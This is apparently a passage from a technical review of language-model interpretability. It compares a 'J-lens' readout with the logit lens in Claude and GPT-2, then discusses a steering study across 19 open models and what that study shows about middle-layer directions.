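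This particular result is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that in Claude, too, the J-lens predicts the next token worse than the logit lens through most of the network. They see this as a virtue because they want the lens to reveal steps on the way to an answer, which trained readouts tend to skip.

In GPT-2 small, the J-lens also did worse at predicting the next few words, by 8 to 9 nats at the layer tested, which means it gave the correct tokens thousands of times less probability. This result is harder to explain, because the J-lens includes effects on future positions and so should do relatively well at this task.

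The replication used only 30 passages, and later 150, but in Sonnet 4.5 the J-lens already outperformed the logit lens at finding intermediates with 10. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each passage improved the J-lens's ranks in early layers up to twentyfold, so unusual states at the start of a text may distort J. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. If GPT-2's layers largely keep the same coordinates, J has little rotation to correct and may mostly add noise. The replication is evidence against the J-lens being a generally better readout, but not against the causal results in Claude, because it didn't test unspoken intermediates or swaps.

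Murphy and Brostow's results on steering are much more favourable. In November 2026, they reported pushing the hidden states of 19 open models, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, along the J-lens vectors of 300 words. In 18 of the models, pushing at 53% depth ranked the chosen word first among 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of the words. In Qwen3-8B, it did so for only 52% of the words at that depth, but for 98.7% at 73% depth.

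The side effects on other words were also fairly predictable. A push towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", by amounts that depend on the J-lens vectors' lengths and the angles between them. The predicted and measured changes had an average rank correlation of 0.70. This is good evidence that J-lens vectors capture how the middle layers influence words in many models, including some much smaller than Claude.

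The steering results are weaker evidence about how much of a normal state lies along those directions. Each push was as long as a typical hidden state at that layer. If the push is at right angles to the original state, it makes up half of the new state's squared length, whereas in Sonnet 4.5 the whole J-space component explains at most 10% of the variance beyond chance. All the words were also English, so the results provide no evidence about whether the middle layers favour English over other languages.
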